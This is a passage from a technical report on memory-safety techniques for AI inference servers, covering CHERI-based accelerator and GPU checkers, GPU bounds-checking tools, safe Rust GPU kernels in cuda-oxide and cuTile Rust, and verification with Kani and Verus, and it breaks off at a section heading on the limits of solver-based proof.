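An accelerator with direct access to main memory bypasses the CPU's capability checks. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) describes CapChecker, a hardware checker between the accelerator and memory. Before a task starts, the CPU loads a capability for each buffer into the checker's table. Multiplying two matrices needs three, one for each input and one for the result. The checker looks up the right capability for each memory request and blocks the request if it is out of bounds. It also clears the tag on anything the accelerator writes, so the accelerator can't forge a capability.

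The checker must identify which buffer each request is meant for. In the stronger design, each buffer has its own hardware connection. If the accelerator has only one connection, the driver puts the buffer's number in the top eight bits of the address. An attacker who controls addresses inside the accelerator might change that number, so this version guarantees separation only between tasks, not between buffers of the same task.

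Computers already have a unit for this purpose, the IOMMU, but it protects whole pages. A 65,536-byte cache block needs 16 table entries in an IOMMU with 4,096-byte pages, but only one in CapChecker. In simulations of 19 benchmarks, CapChecker slowed accelerators by 1.4% on average and increased the circuit area by about 15%. The largest slowdown was 30%, on a very short task.

CapChecker enforces only spatial safety and relies on a trustworthy driver to handle freed memory. Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and Google's TPUs, which manage memory in more complicated ways. They consider Cerebras's AI processors a better fit, but tested only small accelerators generated for an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip.

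### What a buyer can get in 2026

Arm made only about a thousand Morello chips, for research. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption* finds that CHERI is still used mainly for evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. Most organisations using it rely on FPGAs, development boards, prototype chips or early microcontroller designs. Codasip licenses a 64-bit RISC-V core with CHERI to chip makers. In March 2026 lowRISC, which develops open-source chip designs, released CHERI-Mocha, a design that can run Linux (lowRISC, 2026). A company would have to build chips from either design before a data centre could install them.

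The RISC-V standard for CHERI, known as "Y", was still a draft in March 2026, according to the CVA6 developers. In April, Orensanz Martinez (2026) described efforts to make CHERI-Mocha the standard's reference design.

Arm says its new data-centre processor, the AGI CPU, has Meta as its lead customer and OpenAI among its launch partners. Electronic Design's *Arm Now Sells Hyperscaler Server Chips* (2026) reports that the chip has 136 Neoverse V3 cores. These belong to the same family as the core in Morello, but Arm's CHERI extensions remain experimental and aren't part of its standard server architecture.

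### Recompiling or rewriting?

Microsoft's security team thought that porting code to CHERI might cost less than rewriting it in a memory-safe language, but added that this "remains to be demonstrated". The desktop port supports the idea that porting is cheaper, because changing 1,560 lines is far less work than rewriting six million, even if finding and testing each change takes days. Watson and colleagues go further, saying that in one year their project adapted more open-source code than the Rust project had written in its history. But this compares recompiled lines with newly written ones, which take much more work.

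An AI company can't benefit from CHERI's labour saving if it can't buy the processor. Even with a CHERI server, the company couldn't protect its whole inference process on its own, because it couldn't recompile Nvidia's closed libraries. Fil-C has the same limitation. A Rust parser or a hardened C++ library works on the servers the company already has.

If CHERI servers arrive, they would protect the code least likely to be rewritten in a memory-safe language, such as PyTorch's C++ core. With a Rust compiler that supports CHERI, they would also check the bounds of memory accesses in unsafe Rust, where the Firecracker and CrabbyAVIF flaws occurred. A company can prepare cheaply by compiling its C++ code for CHERI and running its tests on an emulator or a development board. This may also reveal memory errors that it can fix on its current machines.

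## Can GPU kernels be made memory-safe?

Programmers can now write many new GPU kernels in safe Rust with almost no loss of speed, but the tools are immature and don't protect the CUDA C++ kernels that inference engines already run. Researchers have designed hardware, including a GPU version of CHERI, that would check existing kernels, but they have tested it only in simulations and prototypes. Nvidia's closed libraries are the hardest to make memory-safe, because only Nvidia can rewrite or recompile them.

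### How threads share a GPU's memory

A programmer writes a CUDA kernel as a function for one thread, and the server launches thousands of threads that run it. CUDA groups the threads into blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's cores in warps of 32 threads. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity of Nvidia's GA100 as 128 cores with 64 warps each, or 262,144 threads.

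Each thread has its own registers and a private local memory for arrays that don't fit in them. The threads of a block also share a small, fast on-chip memory, called shared memory. Every thread can access global memory, where a server keeps the weights and the KV cache. According to *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), overflows can occur in local, shared and global memory, but not in registers or the read-only memory areas.

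On a GPU, the cache-block copy might give each thread one byte to copy:

```cuda
__global__ void copy_block(uint8_t* dst, const uint8_t* src,
                           uint32_t i, uint32_t n) {
    uint32_t t = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;  // thread's number
    if (t < n) dst[i + t] = src[t];
}
```

With 256 threads per block, copying 1,000 bytes takes four blocks, or 1,024 threads, and the test `t < n` keeps the last 24 idle. Without that test, the kernel would copy 24 bytes too many.

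The GPU kernel does not receive the buffer's capacity *c*, so the CPU has to check *i* and *n*. The faulty check from the first section accepts *i* = 4,294,967,280 and *n* = 32. The first 16 threads then write about four gigabytes past the start of the buffer. For the other 16, the sum *i* + *t* wraps around, and they overwrite the buffer's first 16 bytes. A bounds checker would flag only the first 16 threads' writes, because the others are within bounds.

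Data races arise easily on a GPU because CUDA doesn't guarantee the order in which thread blocks run. If a server copies two cache blocks in one kernel launch and gives both the same destination, the result can be a mixture of the two.

### What an overflow can corrupt

Lee and colleagues tested how far an overflow can go before an Nvidia GPU stops it. They allocated two 64-byte buffers at neighbouring 512-byte boundaries and wrote past the end of the first. A write into the padding between them had no effect. A write 512 bytes from the start of the first buffer landed in the second, and the CPU could read the changed data. Only a write two megabytes away made the GPU abort, which suggests that it protects memory in two-megabyte pages. One such page holds 32 of the 65,536-byte cache blocks in the earlier example. An inference server also fills much of the GPU's memory with weights and cache,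 so a write that leaves one page may well land in another valid one.

Earlier researchers turned overflows into attacks. Lee and colleagues describe how Miele overwrote a function pointer on a GPU to make the GPU run a malicious function. The later "mind control" attack used overflows in the GPU kernels of deep-learning frameworks to run arbitrary code and made a model's predictions less accurate. The damage can also extend beyond the GPU. Naylor and colleagues note that Nvidia's nvc++ compiler lets GPU code access the memory of the CPU process that launched it.

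They also cite a survey by Erb and colleagues that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU applications from standard benchmark suites. The survey doesn't show that a client of a production inference server could exploit one. None of the 14 flaws in the earlier table was in a GPU kernel, although that may partly reflect where researchers have looked. Naylor and colleagues accept that GPU code is generally less critical to security than CPU code.

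### Checking existing GPU kernels

cuCatch, GPUShield and GPUArmor all record where each allocation starts and ends, and compare addresses with that record while the GPU kernel runs.

| | cuCatch | GPUShield | GPUArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs new hardware? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Metadata | 4 bytes for every 32 bytes of memory | A table of bounds for each launch | One 32-byte record per allocation |
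| Catches out-of-bounds accesses? | Yes | Yes, for up to 128 buffers | Yes |
| Catches uses of freed memory? | Usually | No | Usually |
| Average slowdown | Nearly 36% | 0.8% | 8% |

cuCatch is a debugging tool that works entirely in software. Its compiler identifies the root pointers, from which a GPU kernel derives all its other pointers. It looks up their bounds when the GPU kernel starts and carries those bounds along through the pointer arithmetic. The lookup table takes up 12.5% of the memory it covers, so on an 80 GB GPU it would take 10 GB away from the weights and the KV cache.

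GPUShield, designed by Lee and colleagues, puts an encrypted buffer number in the unused top bits of each pointer. The driver fills a table with the buffers' bounds before launch, and the hardware uses the number to find the right entry. To save time, it checks the lowest and highest addresses of a whole group of threads rather than every address. But newer processors leave only seven top bits free, enough for 128 buffers. The table also stays fixed while the GPU kernel runs, so it can't reflect memory the program frees in the meantime. Naylor and colleagues add that an attacker could forge a buffer number, or a pointer of the kind GPUShield exempts from checks for speed.

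Nvidia's cuCatch team designed GPUArmor as a faster successor. In *GPUArmor*, Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2026) examined 28 CUDA kernels and found that some had over 1,000 live allocations, but none worked with more than seven at a time. Their design therefore keeps records of allocations in a search tree and gives each GPU core a cache that holds eight of them. Even the program with the most allocations, 1,184, would need only about 38 KB of records. New GPU instructions find the relevant record and use it to check each memory access.

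GPUArmor tags allocations and their pointers to catch uses of freed memory, much as Arm's memory tagging does. The tags are seven bits long and two of the 128 possible values have special uses, so an old pointer has about a 1 in 126 chance of matching the new tag after the program reuses the memory.

The slowdowns in the table come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide. Ibn Ziad and colleagues simulated programs for scientific computing, 5G decoding and graphics, but no language model. Their 36% figure for cuCatch also makes their new design look better, though cuCatch is their own earlier work.

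None of the three checkers would separate tenants in vLLM's KV cache, because they would treat its whole pool of blocks as a single allocation.

### CHERI on a GPU

A CHERI pointer carries its own bounds, so the GPU needs no table of allocations. A server could also narrow a pointer to one cache block before passing it to a GPU kernel. But CHERI doubles the width of every register that can hold a pointer, and GPUs have far more registers than CPUs.

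Naylor and colleagues added CHERI to SIMTight, an open-source RISC-V GPU core, and cut the extra register storage it needs from 103% to 14%. The threads in a warp usually work on different elements of the same array, so their pointers have different addresses but the same bounds and permissions, which the core can store once for the whole warp. No benchmark used more than half of its registers for capabilities, so they forecast that a compiler enforcing that limit would reduce the extra storage to 7%.

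GPU kernels seldom read or set bounds, so all the execution lanes share one unit for these operations. Sharing it cut the added logic from 32% of the core's area to 18%. The remaining logic is slightly larger than one extra multiplier per lane, and its share of the area should be smaller in a commercial GPU with more features.

The 14 benchmarks ran 1.6% slower on average, and none needed source code changes. The programs that slowed most on Morello were full of pointers, whereas GPU kernels mostly read long arrays. However, the prototype has a single core without caches, and the benchmarks are small programs such as vector addition and sorting. Naylor and colleagues tested CHERI only against out-of-bounds accesses, not uses of freed memory. They also turned off one compiler optimization in both versions because CHERI's compiler doesn't support it yet, so the slowdown relative to fully optimized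 code might currently be more than 1.6%.

### Is CHERI cheaper than Rust?

Naylor and colleagues also translated the benchmarks into Rust. The Rust versions ran 46% slower than the C++ ones on average, and bounds checks alone accounted for 34%. On these figures, CHERI has far lower run-time overhead than Rust.

But bounds checks slow the Rust port. Each thread calculates its array index from its thread number, and the compiler usually can't determine how that number relates to the array's length, so it leaves a check at each access.

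*Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) introduces cuTile Rust, in which programmers write GPU kernels in terms of tiles, or rectangular pieces of an array, instead of single threads. Checks at every access slowed a matrix multiplication by 17% and an attention kernel by 22%. After the compiler removed or moved the checks, the slowdowns were 0% and 2%.

The claim that CHERI has lower overhead therefore holds for CUDA-style code translated directly into Rust, but not for Rust in general. The 1.6% and 0–2% figures come from different GPUs and programs, so they don't show which approach is faster at its best. CHERI would protect existing C++ code after recompilation, whereas cuTile Rust requires new code but runs on GPUs that companies can buy. Run times also don't reflect the chip area CHERI takes up, which designers could otherwise use for more arithmetic units.

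### What Triton and cuTile leave unchecked

Triton (a programming language, not Nvidia's inference server) and cuTile Python also let programmers work with tiles. The compiler decides how to divide each tile among threads, when to use shared memory and where threads must wait for one another. This removes many of the ways a programmer could cause a data race within a block.

The programmer still chooses where each tile program, the code that handles one tile, stores its result. Elibol and colleagues give an example from attention, which models split into several parallel heads. A GPU kernel rearranges the heads' outputs so that they lie side by side. The correct destination for a tile is [*b*, *m*, *h*], where *h* is the head number. If the programmer writes [*b*, *m*, 0] instead, the program still compiles, but all the heads write to the same place.

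In ten runs of the faulty version, about 8% of the output values changed from one run to the next, and 98–99% differed from the intended result. Every write was within bounds, so none of the hardware checks above would have caught the error. If the programmer left out the request number instead of the head number, one customer's data could overwrite another's.

### Three tiers in cuda-oxide

cuda-oxide is Nvidia's compiler for GPU kernels written in Rust one thread at a time. It uses the standard Rust compiler's front end, so the ownership and borrowing rules apply within each thread. But those rules don't account for thousands of threads starting with the same pointer. NVIDIA's *The Safety Model* divides GPU kernels into three tiers according to how much the compiler can check.

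The first tier requires no unsafe code. Its standard example, vecadd, adds two arrays:

```rust
#[kernel]
pub fn vecadd(a: &[f32], b: &[f32], mut c: DisjointSlice<f32>) {
    // gives this thread its own element, or None if out of range
    if let Some((slot, me)) = c.get_mut_indexed() {
        let i = me.get();          // this thread's number
        *slot = a[i] + b[i];
    }
}
```

The output `c` is a `DisjointSlice`, which allows safe code to write only to the element that matches a `ThreadIndex`. Only trusted functions can create a `ThreadIndex`, and they calculate it from numbers that the hardware assigns. In a one-dimensional launch, the index is *b* × *D* + *t*, where *b* is the block's number, *D* is the number of threads per block, and *t* is the thread's number within the block. Since *t* is always less than *D*, dividing the index by *D* gives *b* with remainder *t*, so no two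 threads can have the same index. A thread can't copy its `ThreadIndex` or pass it to another thread.

For two-dimensional data, the index is the row times the row length, plus the column. Different row lengths can give the same index. For example, row 2 of a 128-column array and row 1 of a 256-column array both start at 256. The row length is therefore part of the type, so the compiler rejects a mismatch. If the program learns the row length only at launch, the programmer has to use unsafe code and make sure all threads use the same length.

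The second tier covers GPU kernels in which threads cooperate, for example through shared memory. All the threads must finish writing before any thread reads the others' results, and the compiler can't check this. The programmer marks these operations as unsafe and is responsible for the synchronization. Misusing some operations between the threads of a warp can also make the GPU hang without an error message.

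In the third tier, the programmer directly controls specialized hardware, such as the tensor cores that multiply matrices, and every call is unsafe. NVIDIA says most application programmers won't need this tier and compares it to the level at which developers build CUTLASS. But vLLM gets matrix kernels from CUTLASS, so the third tier covers much of the code that most affects an inference engine's speed.

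The May 2026 documentation also lists a gap in the first tier. cuda-oxide accepts a writable slice, `&mut [T]`, as a kernel parameter but gives every thread the same pointer. A kernel with such a parameter could therefore contain a data race even without any unsafe code. NVIDIA tells programmers to treat every line of such a kernel as unsafe.

Even when source code is correct, a compiler bug can make the compiled code wrong. In several cases where cuda-oxide could silently generate wrong GPU code, version 0.2.0 gives a build error instead, according to *NVIDIA CUDA-Oxide 0.2.0* (2026). *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* (Kjeka, 2026) reports that valid Rust could also crash the Rust project's own compiler for Nvidia GPUs or cause it to produce wrong code. The project addressed this by dropping support for older GPUs and drivers in Rust 1.97.

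### Ownership of tiles in cuTile Rust

cuTile Rust avoids the attention bug by dividing the output before launch. To add two arrays of 1,024 numbers, for example, the CPU can split the output into eight pieces of 128. Each tile program gets exclusive access to one piece and read-only access to the inputs. It stores its result without naming a destination, so there is no index to get wrong.

A tile program can also own several pieces, which lets a matrix multiplication reuse data it has already loaded. The programmer chooses from a family of rules that assign each piece to exactly one program. The CPU can't access the output until the GPU has finished.

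Elibol and colleagues prove that GPU kernels in safe cuTile Rust have no data races. For array data, the proof considers two accesses to the same location, at least one of which is a write:

1. If they come from different tile programs, they can't overlap, because the write stays in a piece that only one program can access.
2. If they come from the same program and one uses a read-only input, they can't overlap either, because inputs and outputs occupy separate memory.
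3. If both use the program's own writable piece, the compiler has fixed their order.

cuTile Rust compiles GPU kernels into Tile IR, and the person who wrote Tile IR's memory model confirmed the argument. But the proof assumes that the compilers, the runtime libraries and CUDA's ordering of work are correct. This trusted computing base is large, since the part of cuTile Rust that generates Tile IR has about 50,000 lines of code by itself.

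Bounds are a separate matter. For a tile of length *t* in an array of length *e*, the tile's number *i* must satisfy 0 ≤ *i* and *i* × *t* < *e*. (If the last tile extends past the end of the array, Tile IR discards the excess writes.) The compiler handles each such condition at the cheapest point it can find:

| Where the check happens | Matrix multiplication | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, because the compiler proves the condition | 1 | 3 |
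| On the CPU, once before launch | 3 | 2 |
| On the GPU, once before a loop | 0 | 4 |
| On the GPU, at each access | 0 | 0 |

This should work well for a single cache-block copy, because the CPU has *i* and *n* before launch. It is less suited to a GPU kernel that handles many requests and reads the position of each cache block from a table in GPU memory. Checks on values loaded from GPU memory have to stay in the GPU kernel. Writes whose destinations depend on such values need unsafe code, unless the program can confine those writes to the pieces it owns. A server that manages its KV cache the way vLLM does would probably run into both limits.

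On Nvidia's B200 GPU, a large matrix multiplication in safe cuTile Rust reached 98% of the speed of cuBLAS and matched an unsafe version to within 0.1%. For small matrices, the safe version was up to 3% slower than the unsafe one. Elibol and colleagues also tested Grout, an inference engine built on cuTile Rust:

| | Grout | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on an RTX 5090, tokens per second | 170.9 | 164.3 | 166.2 |
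| Qwen3-32B on a B200, tokens per second | 81.6 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-32B on a B200, time to process a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 513.8 ms | 491.6 ms | 507.1 ms |

Grout ran one request at a time in these tests, while a commercial server would process many together. Nvidia employs most of the researchers, and they took the measurements before making some safety fixes to the CPU-side code. Even so, the results are good evidence that ownership and bounds checks don't have to slow down dense matrix and attention kernels.

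Of Grout's 25 GPU kernels, 22 contain no unsafe code, and the other three contain six one-line unsafe blocks in total. Grout still calls cuBLAS for its dense projections, the large matrix multiplications that make up much of a model's arithmetic.

### How much code these tools reach

In September 2026 Nvidia announced CUDA Rust, which consists of cuda-oxide for thread-by-thread code and cuTile Rust for tiles. Nvidia's *Introducing CUDA Rust* (2026) advises programmers to try tiles first. It describes the C++ and Python versions of CUDA as mature, but Nvidia expects work on the Rust tools to continue "into 2027 and beyond". Desde Linux's *NVIDIA Anuncia CUDA Rust* reports that neither tool was ready for production at the time, and describes cuda-oxide as an early alpha and cuTile Rust as further along. Two Rust projects for running models, Candle and mistral.rs, already offer cuTile Rust as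 an option.

cuda-oxide has since reached version 0.3, which no longer needs a preview version of Rust. Phoronix's *CUDA Oxide 0.3 Vastly Improves Rust Support For NVIDIA CUDA Programming* reports that the release includes an experimental Rust version of CuTe, a part of CUTLASS, that can run a complete eight-billion-parameter model. Phoronix still calls the compiler experimental.

Older projects offer less protection or have different aims. Rust-CUDA also compiles Rust for Nvidia GPUs, but its kernels need unsafe code even to use shared memory. CubeCL lets programmers write thread-by-thread kernels in Rust for several kinds of hardware.

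These languages protect only the GPU kernels written in them, so an inference engine's existing FlashAttention, FlashInfer and CUTLASS kernels get no protection. Nvidia plans to let CUDA code in Rust, C++ and Python work together, so a team could replace one kernel at a time, starting with those that handle positions or lengths supplied by clients.

Closed libraries such as cuBLAS are harder to protect because cuCatch, GPUArmor and CHERI all require recompilation. GPUArmor also skips pointers without a tag so that it works with libraries that don't support it, but this can leave those libraries' memory accesses unchecked. A variant called GPUArmor-Binary needs no recompilation and slowed programs by 2.2% in simulation, but it depends on hardware that Nvidia would have to build.

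For now, a team can test compiled GPU code with Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer. Ibn Ziad and colleagues put its slowdown at more than 10%, and it can miss an out-of-bounds access that lands in another valid allocation. For closed libraries in production, the most practical protection is to check every size and position on the CPU before the call.

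## What do the Rust verifiers Kani and Verus add?

Kani and Verus can prove, before a Rust program runs, that it won't panic and that it computes the right result. They can also check much of the unsafe code that Rust's compiler leaves to the programmer. Using Kani takes little more than writing an unusual kind of test, but it works best on small functions and checks only single-threaded execution. Verus can cover a whole component, including rules about which tenant owns what, but its larger projects needed two to five lines of specification and proof per line of code. Neither tool covers the C++ and CUDA libraries that a Rust inference server would call.

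### How Kani checks a function

Kani, an open-source tool developed at AWS, is a model checker, which means it examines all of a program's possible runs instead of trying some of them. The programmer writes a proof harness, which looks like a unit test but leaves the inputs open. This one calls the Rust version of the cache-block copy:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_copy_block() {
    let mut dst = [0u8; 64];
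    let src: [u8; 32] = kani::any();   // any 32 bytes
    let i: u32 = kani::any();          // any offset
    let n: u32 = kani::any();          // any length
    copy_block(&mut dst, &src, i, n);
}
```

Each `kani::any()` stands for every possible value of its type, so the harness covers all 2⁶⁴ combinations of *i* and *n*. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe what happens next:

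1. Kani uses Rust's own compiler to translate the code into an intermediate form. It then adds a check wherever the code could panic or cause one of the kinds of undefined behaviour that Kani covers, such as following an invalid pointer.
2. It replaces each loop with *k* copies of the loop's body, a step called unwinding. After the last copy it adds a check that the loop has finished.
3. It gives each assignment a variable of its own, which turns the program into a set of equations *E*.
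4. It passes the formula *E* ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬φₘ) to a solver, where φ₁ to φₘ are the checks.

A solution to this formula is a set of inputs that makes at least one check fail. Kani can turn it into an ordinary Rust test that reproduces the failure. If the formula has no solution, every check holds for every input the harness allows.

The cache-block copy would fail because *i* + *n* can overflow, as in the first section. If the programmer made the function return an error for any range that doesn't fit, the harness should pass. A pass would establish the second of the four guarantees, no run-time errors, for these two buffers. To approach functional correctness, the programmer would add assertions about the bytes in `dst` after the copy.

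### When a result is complete

The check after the last copy of a loop shows whether *k* was large enough. If some input could keep the loop running longer, the check fails and Kani doesn't report a proof. If the check passes, the copies cover every possible run of the loop.

A *k* large enough for a complete result can still be impractical. Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, uses Euclid's algorithm to find greatest common divisors. For 64-bit numbers the loop runs at most 93 times, so 94 copies are enough, but the solver hadn't finished after an hour.

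Programmers therefore often limit the inputs, either with fixed sizes or with the `kani::assume` command. The harness above covers every *i* and *n*, but only a 64-byte destination and a 32-byte source. A pass proves nothing about a 65,536-byte cache block, although a mistake in the range check would probably show up at small sizes too. Assumptions also need review, because a harness whose assumptions contradict each other passes without checking anything.

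A loop contract removes the dependence on *k*. The programmer writes an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every iteration. For a loop that copies a cache block byte by byte, the invariant would be that the bytes copied so far match the source and the others haven't changed. Kani checks that the invariant holds at the start and that, if it holds before an iteration, it still holds afterward. This takes two passes through the loop body, whether the loop copies 32 bytes or 65,536.

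With a loop contract, Kani verified the divisor function in 0.54 seconds. However, the function's own contract guaranteed only that the result was positive, so a function that always returned 1 would have satisfied it. The loop invariant implies that the result divides both inputs, but the solver couldn't derive that automatically.

Contracts also make larger programs easier to check. Once Kani has verified a function against its contract, other harnesses can use the contract in place of the function's code. A programmer can also substitute a hand-written stand-in, called a stub, but Kani doesn't check that a stub behaves like the original.

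### Bugs in Firecracker and other projects

Firecracker's developers run 34 Kani harnesses on every code change, which takes 21 minutes. The harnesses found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its input/output limit by up to 0.01%. They also found that a virtual machine could make Firecracker panic at start-up by placing a data queue in a reserved address range. Neither flaw was severe. Each Firecracker process runs only one virtual machine, so the panic would mainly have hurt the customer who caused it.

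The Kani project (2022) published an example in which such a harness models a hostile virtual machine. Firecracker's disk device reads requests from memory that the virtual machine controls. The harness replaced this memory with a stub that returned arbitrary values, and Kani showed within seconds that the device rejects any request whose buffers are in a forbidden order. The developers estimated that checking the same inputs with tests would take 2⁵¹² test cases. Because of the stub, however, the proof didn't cover the code that accesses the real memory.

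Kani also didn't prevent the out-of-bounds write that AWS patched in Firecracker in April 2026. According to AWS, a virtual machine could cause the write by changing a device's queue settings after activating the device. AWS doesn't mention whether any harness covered this code, but a harness that checks one request at a time would have missed the flaw because the flaw depends on the order of two events.

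Delmas and colleagues list eleven bugs that Kani found in four projects. They slightly overstate the result when they say that testing and fuzzing had missed these bugs, because fuzzing independently found one in under a minute, and for the six in Hifitime, a time-management library, they compare Kani only with tests. The best evidence comes from s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol. A function that decides how much data fits into a packet went wrong near the point where the length field grows from one byte to two. Fuzzing didn't find the error in more than ten minutes and 16,777,216 runs, while Kani found it in 20 seconds.

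The eleven bugs are panics, overflows and wrong results. None appears to be a memory-safety error, as one would expect in code that Rust's compiler has already checked. One of Hifitime's bugs was a wrong sign in the conversion of some negative durations. An existing test had the wrong answer as its expected value, presumably because someone had copied it from the program's output. The contract exposed the mistake because the researchers, working with an AI coding assistant, had derived the contract from the documented meaning of the data type.

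### Rust's standard library

Almost every Rust program depends on the standard library, which contains about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe functions with unsafe code inside. Since November 2024 the Rust Foundation has run a public contest, with cash rewards, to verify it. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, report the results:

| | Number |
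|---|---|
| Functions in the library | 33,955 |
| Harnesses that Kani generated automatically | 16,748 |
| Generated harnesses that passed | 11,970 |
| Kani harnesses that contributors wrote by hand | 725 |
| Functions that Kani verified against a contract | 989 |

Delmas and colleagues say the project verifies over 16,000 harnesses for each code change, but 4,778 of those fail. The causes include timeouts, unsupported features and library functions for which Kani has no model. Passing harnesses also vary in how much they establish. For 622 unsafe functions, Kani found no error on any input, even though nobody had specified when they are safe to use. These functions may be harmless, or they may break rules that Kani doesn't check. The 989 functions with contracts provide the strongest results, but they make up only 3% of the library.

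The project found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. It did find missing `unsafe` labels and incorrect safety comments. Randomized testing, rather than proof, also showed that some processor-specific functions returned wrong results. Cook and colleagues take the absence of vulnerabilities as a sign that the library's existing tests work well. They also rely on Miri, an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour while a program runs. A team that verifies heavily tested Rust code should therefore expect more certainty rather than a long list of bugs.

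Kani doesn't check for three kinds of bugs that matter for a server: data races, violations of Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same memory, and errors inside C and C++ functions that Rust calls.

### Specification, proof and code in one language

Verus lets programmers write specifications and proofs in an extended form of Rust, next to the code they describe. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A specification function defines what a prime is, and a proof function establishes that no even number above 2 is prime. An executable function tests whether a 64-bit number is prime, and Verus checks that the function's answer always agrees with the definition. Verus removes the specifications and proofs when it compiles the program, so they don't slow the program down.

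A contract for the cache-block copy might look like the one below. The destination `dst` holds one layer of the KV cache in blocks of 65,536 bytes, and `owner` lists the tenant of each block. The symbol `@` turns a Rust array into a mathematical sequence.

```rust
// the block that contains byte k belongs to tenant t
spec fn owns(owner: Seq<u64>, t: u64, k: int) -> bool {
    owner[k / 65536] == t
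}

fn copy_block(dst: &mut Vec<u8>, src: &[u8], i: u32, n: u32,
              t: u64, owner: &Vec<u64>)
    requires
        n <= src@.len(),
        i + n <= old(dst)@.len(),
        forall|k: int| i <= k < i + n ==> owns(owner@, t, k),
    ensures
        dst@.len() == old(dst)@.len(),
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < dst@.len() ==> dst@[k] ==
            (if i <= k < i + n { src@[k - i] } else { old(dst)@[k] }),
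```

Every caller has to prove the conditions under `requires` and can then rely on those under `ensures`. The sum *i* + *n* in the contract is a mathematical integer, so it can't wrap. If the caller first tests that *n* ≤ *c* and *i* ≤ *c* − *n*, where *c* is the length of `dst`, the solver can prove without help that *i* + *n* ≤ *c*. If the caller instead tested a wrapping 32-bit sum, that would establish only that (*i* + *n*) mod 2³² ≤ *c*. This doesn't imply the required condition, so Verus would reject the program.

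The third condition under `requires` is that the blocks belong to the tenant making the request, which Rust's types alone don't check. A caller can satisfy it by looking up the blocks in the table and refusing the request if any belongs to another tenant. If the programmer forgets the lookup, the program fails verification.

However, the proof relies on the table being correct. The cache manager would need its own specification, for example that a block is reassigned only after the previous tenant's request has finished. Prefix caching complicates this, because several tenants may be allowed to read the same block. The specification would have to list the permitted readers of each block, and somebody would have to decide who they are. Reads also need their own contract, because a contract on writes would miss a request that reads stale cache contents.

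### How ownership simplifies the proof

To verify a similar function in C, a programmer would also have to prove that `dst`, `src` and `owner` don't overlap. Otherwise, a write to the cache could change the source or the ownership table during the copy. In Rust, `&mut` guarantees exclusive access to `dst`, so Verus can treat the three as separate sequences. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verus* that this lets Rust's fast type checker do most of the reasoning about memory and leaves the solver with much smaller formulas. In their tests, Verus verified code 3 to 61 times faster than earlier tools.

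Some data structures need raw pointers, whose safety Rust's type checker doesn't enforce. Verus pairs such a pointer with a permission that exists only in the proof. The permission follows Rust's ownership rules, so code can't copy it, and freeing the memory uses it up. Code that follows the pointer afterwards no longer has the permission, so it fails verification. A cache manager could use the same technique for blocks it returns to its pool, without the run-time overhead of a handle.

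Other Rust verifiers use related methods. Prusti uses the Viper verification framework to check safe Rust code against contracts. Creusot translates Rust into the language of the Why3 verification platform and represents a writable reference partly by the value it will have when the borrow ends. Aeneas turns Rust functions into definitions in a proof assistant such as Lean, where people can write proofs that a solver wouldn't find.

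### What verified systems have cost

Lattuada and colleagues tested Verus on five systems, including an operating system's page table, a memory allocator and a storage system that can recover from crashes. Together these have about 6,100 lines of executable code and 31,000 lines of proof, or 5.1 lines of proof per line of code. The Kani proofs for Hifitime are much shorter, with 125 contract annotations and 153 harnesses for a library of 9,500 lines, but they cover simpler properties.

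Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atmosphere*, used Verus to build a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary processes. They also measured several earlier Verus projects on the same server:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification and proof | Ratio | Time to verify on one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NrOS page table | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3:1 | 1 min 52 s |
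| mimalloc memory allocator | 3,178 | 13,703 | 4.3:1 | 8 min 12 s |
| VeriSMo, for confidential virtual machines | 7,915 | 16,101 | 2.0:1 | 61 min 24 s |
| Atmosphere | 6,048 | 20,098 | 3.3:1 | 3 min 29 s |

A low ratio doesn't necessarily make a proof quick to check. VeriSMo's developers wrote fewer hints and gave the solver more time, so programmers wait longer to learn whether a change has broken something. Atmosphere verifies in 15 seconds on a modern laptop using all threads.

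Atmosphere took less than 2.5 person-years, including about 1.5 for the verified parts, though Chen and colleagues' paper also puts those parts at roughly 14 months. These estimates imply between 340 and 430 lines of verified code per person-month. That time includes two earlier versions that the developers largely rewrote, one of them mainly to learn Verus, so a team's second project might go faster. But the developers were researchers who could design the kernel around the proof, and a company verifying an existing server wouldn't have that freedom.

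Atmosphere's most important design choice was to keep the permissions for all objects of a kind in one table, so that a single statement can cover every object at once. A hierarchy of permissions requires proofs by induction, which solvers handle badly. Atmosphere's page table needed 4.4 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 13.3 for the NrOS version. In one difficult part of the proof, about 30 lines replaced about 200.

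The verified Atmosphere kernel is nearly as fast as seL4, a verified kernel written in C, at handling calls between processes. A call and its reply took 1,058 processor cycles on Atmosphere and 1,026 on seL4. Working in batches of 32, an unverified network driver running on Atmosphere handled 14.2 million packets per second, the most the connection allowed.

Chen and colleagues also proved a form of noninterference, the strongest of the four guarantees. In their example, two untrusted groups of processes, A and B, can both communicate with a verified process V but not with each other. No system call by A changes anything B can observe through the kernel. In a shared AI service, the inference engine would take V's place and need its own proof. It would be much harder to verify than V, which has only one thread and does very little. Chen and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover timing. Processes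 can still affect each other's speed through shared processor caches, and a long system call can delay others because the kernel handles them one at a time.

### Limits of solver-based proof

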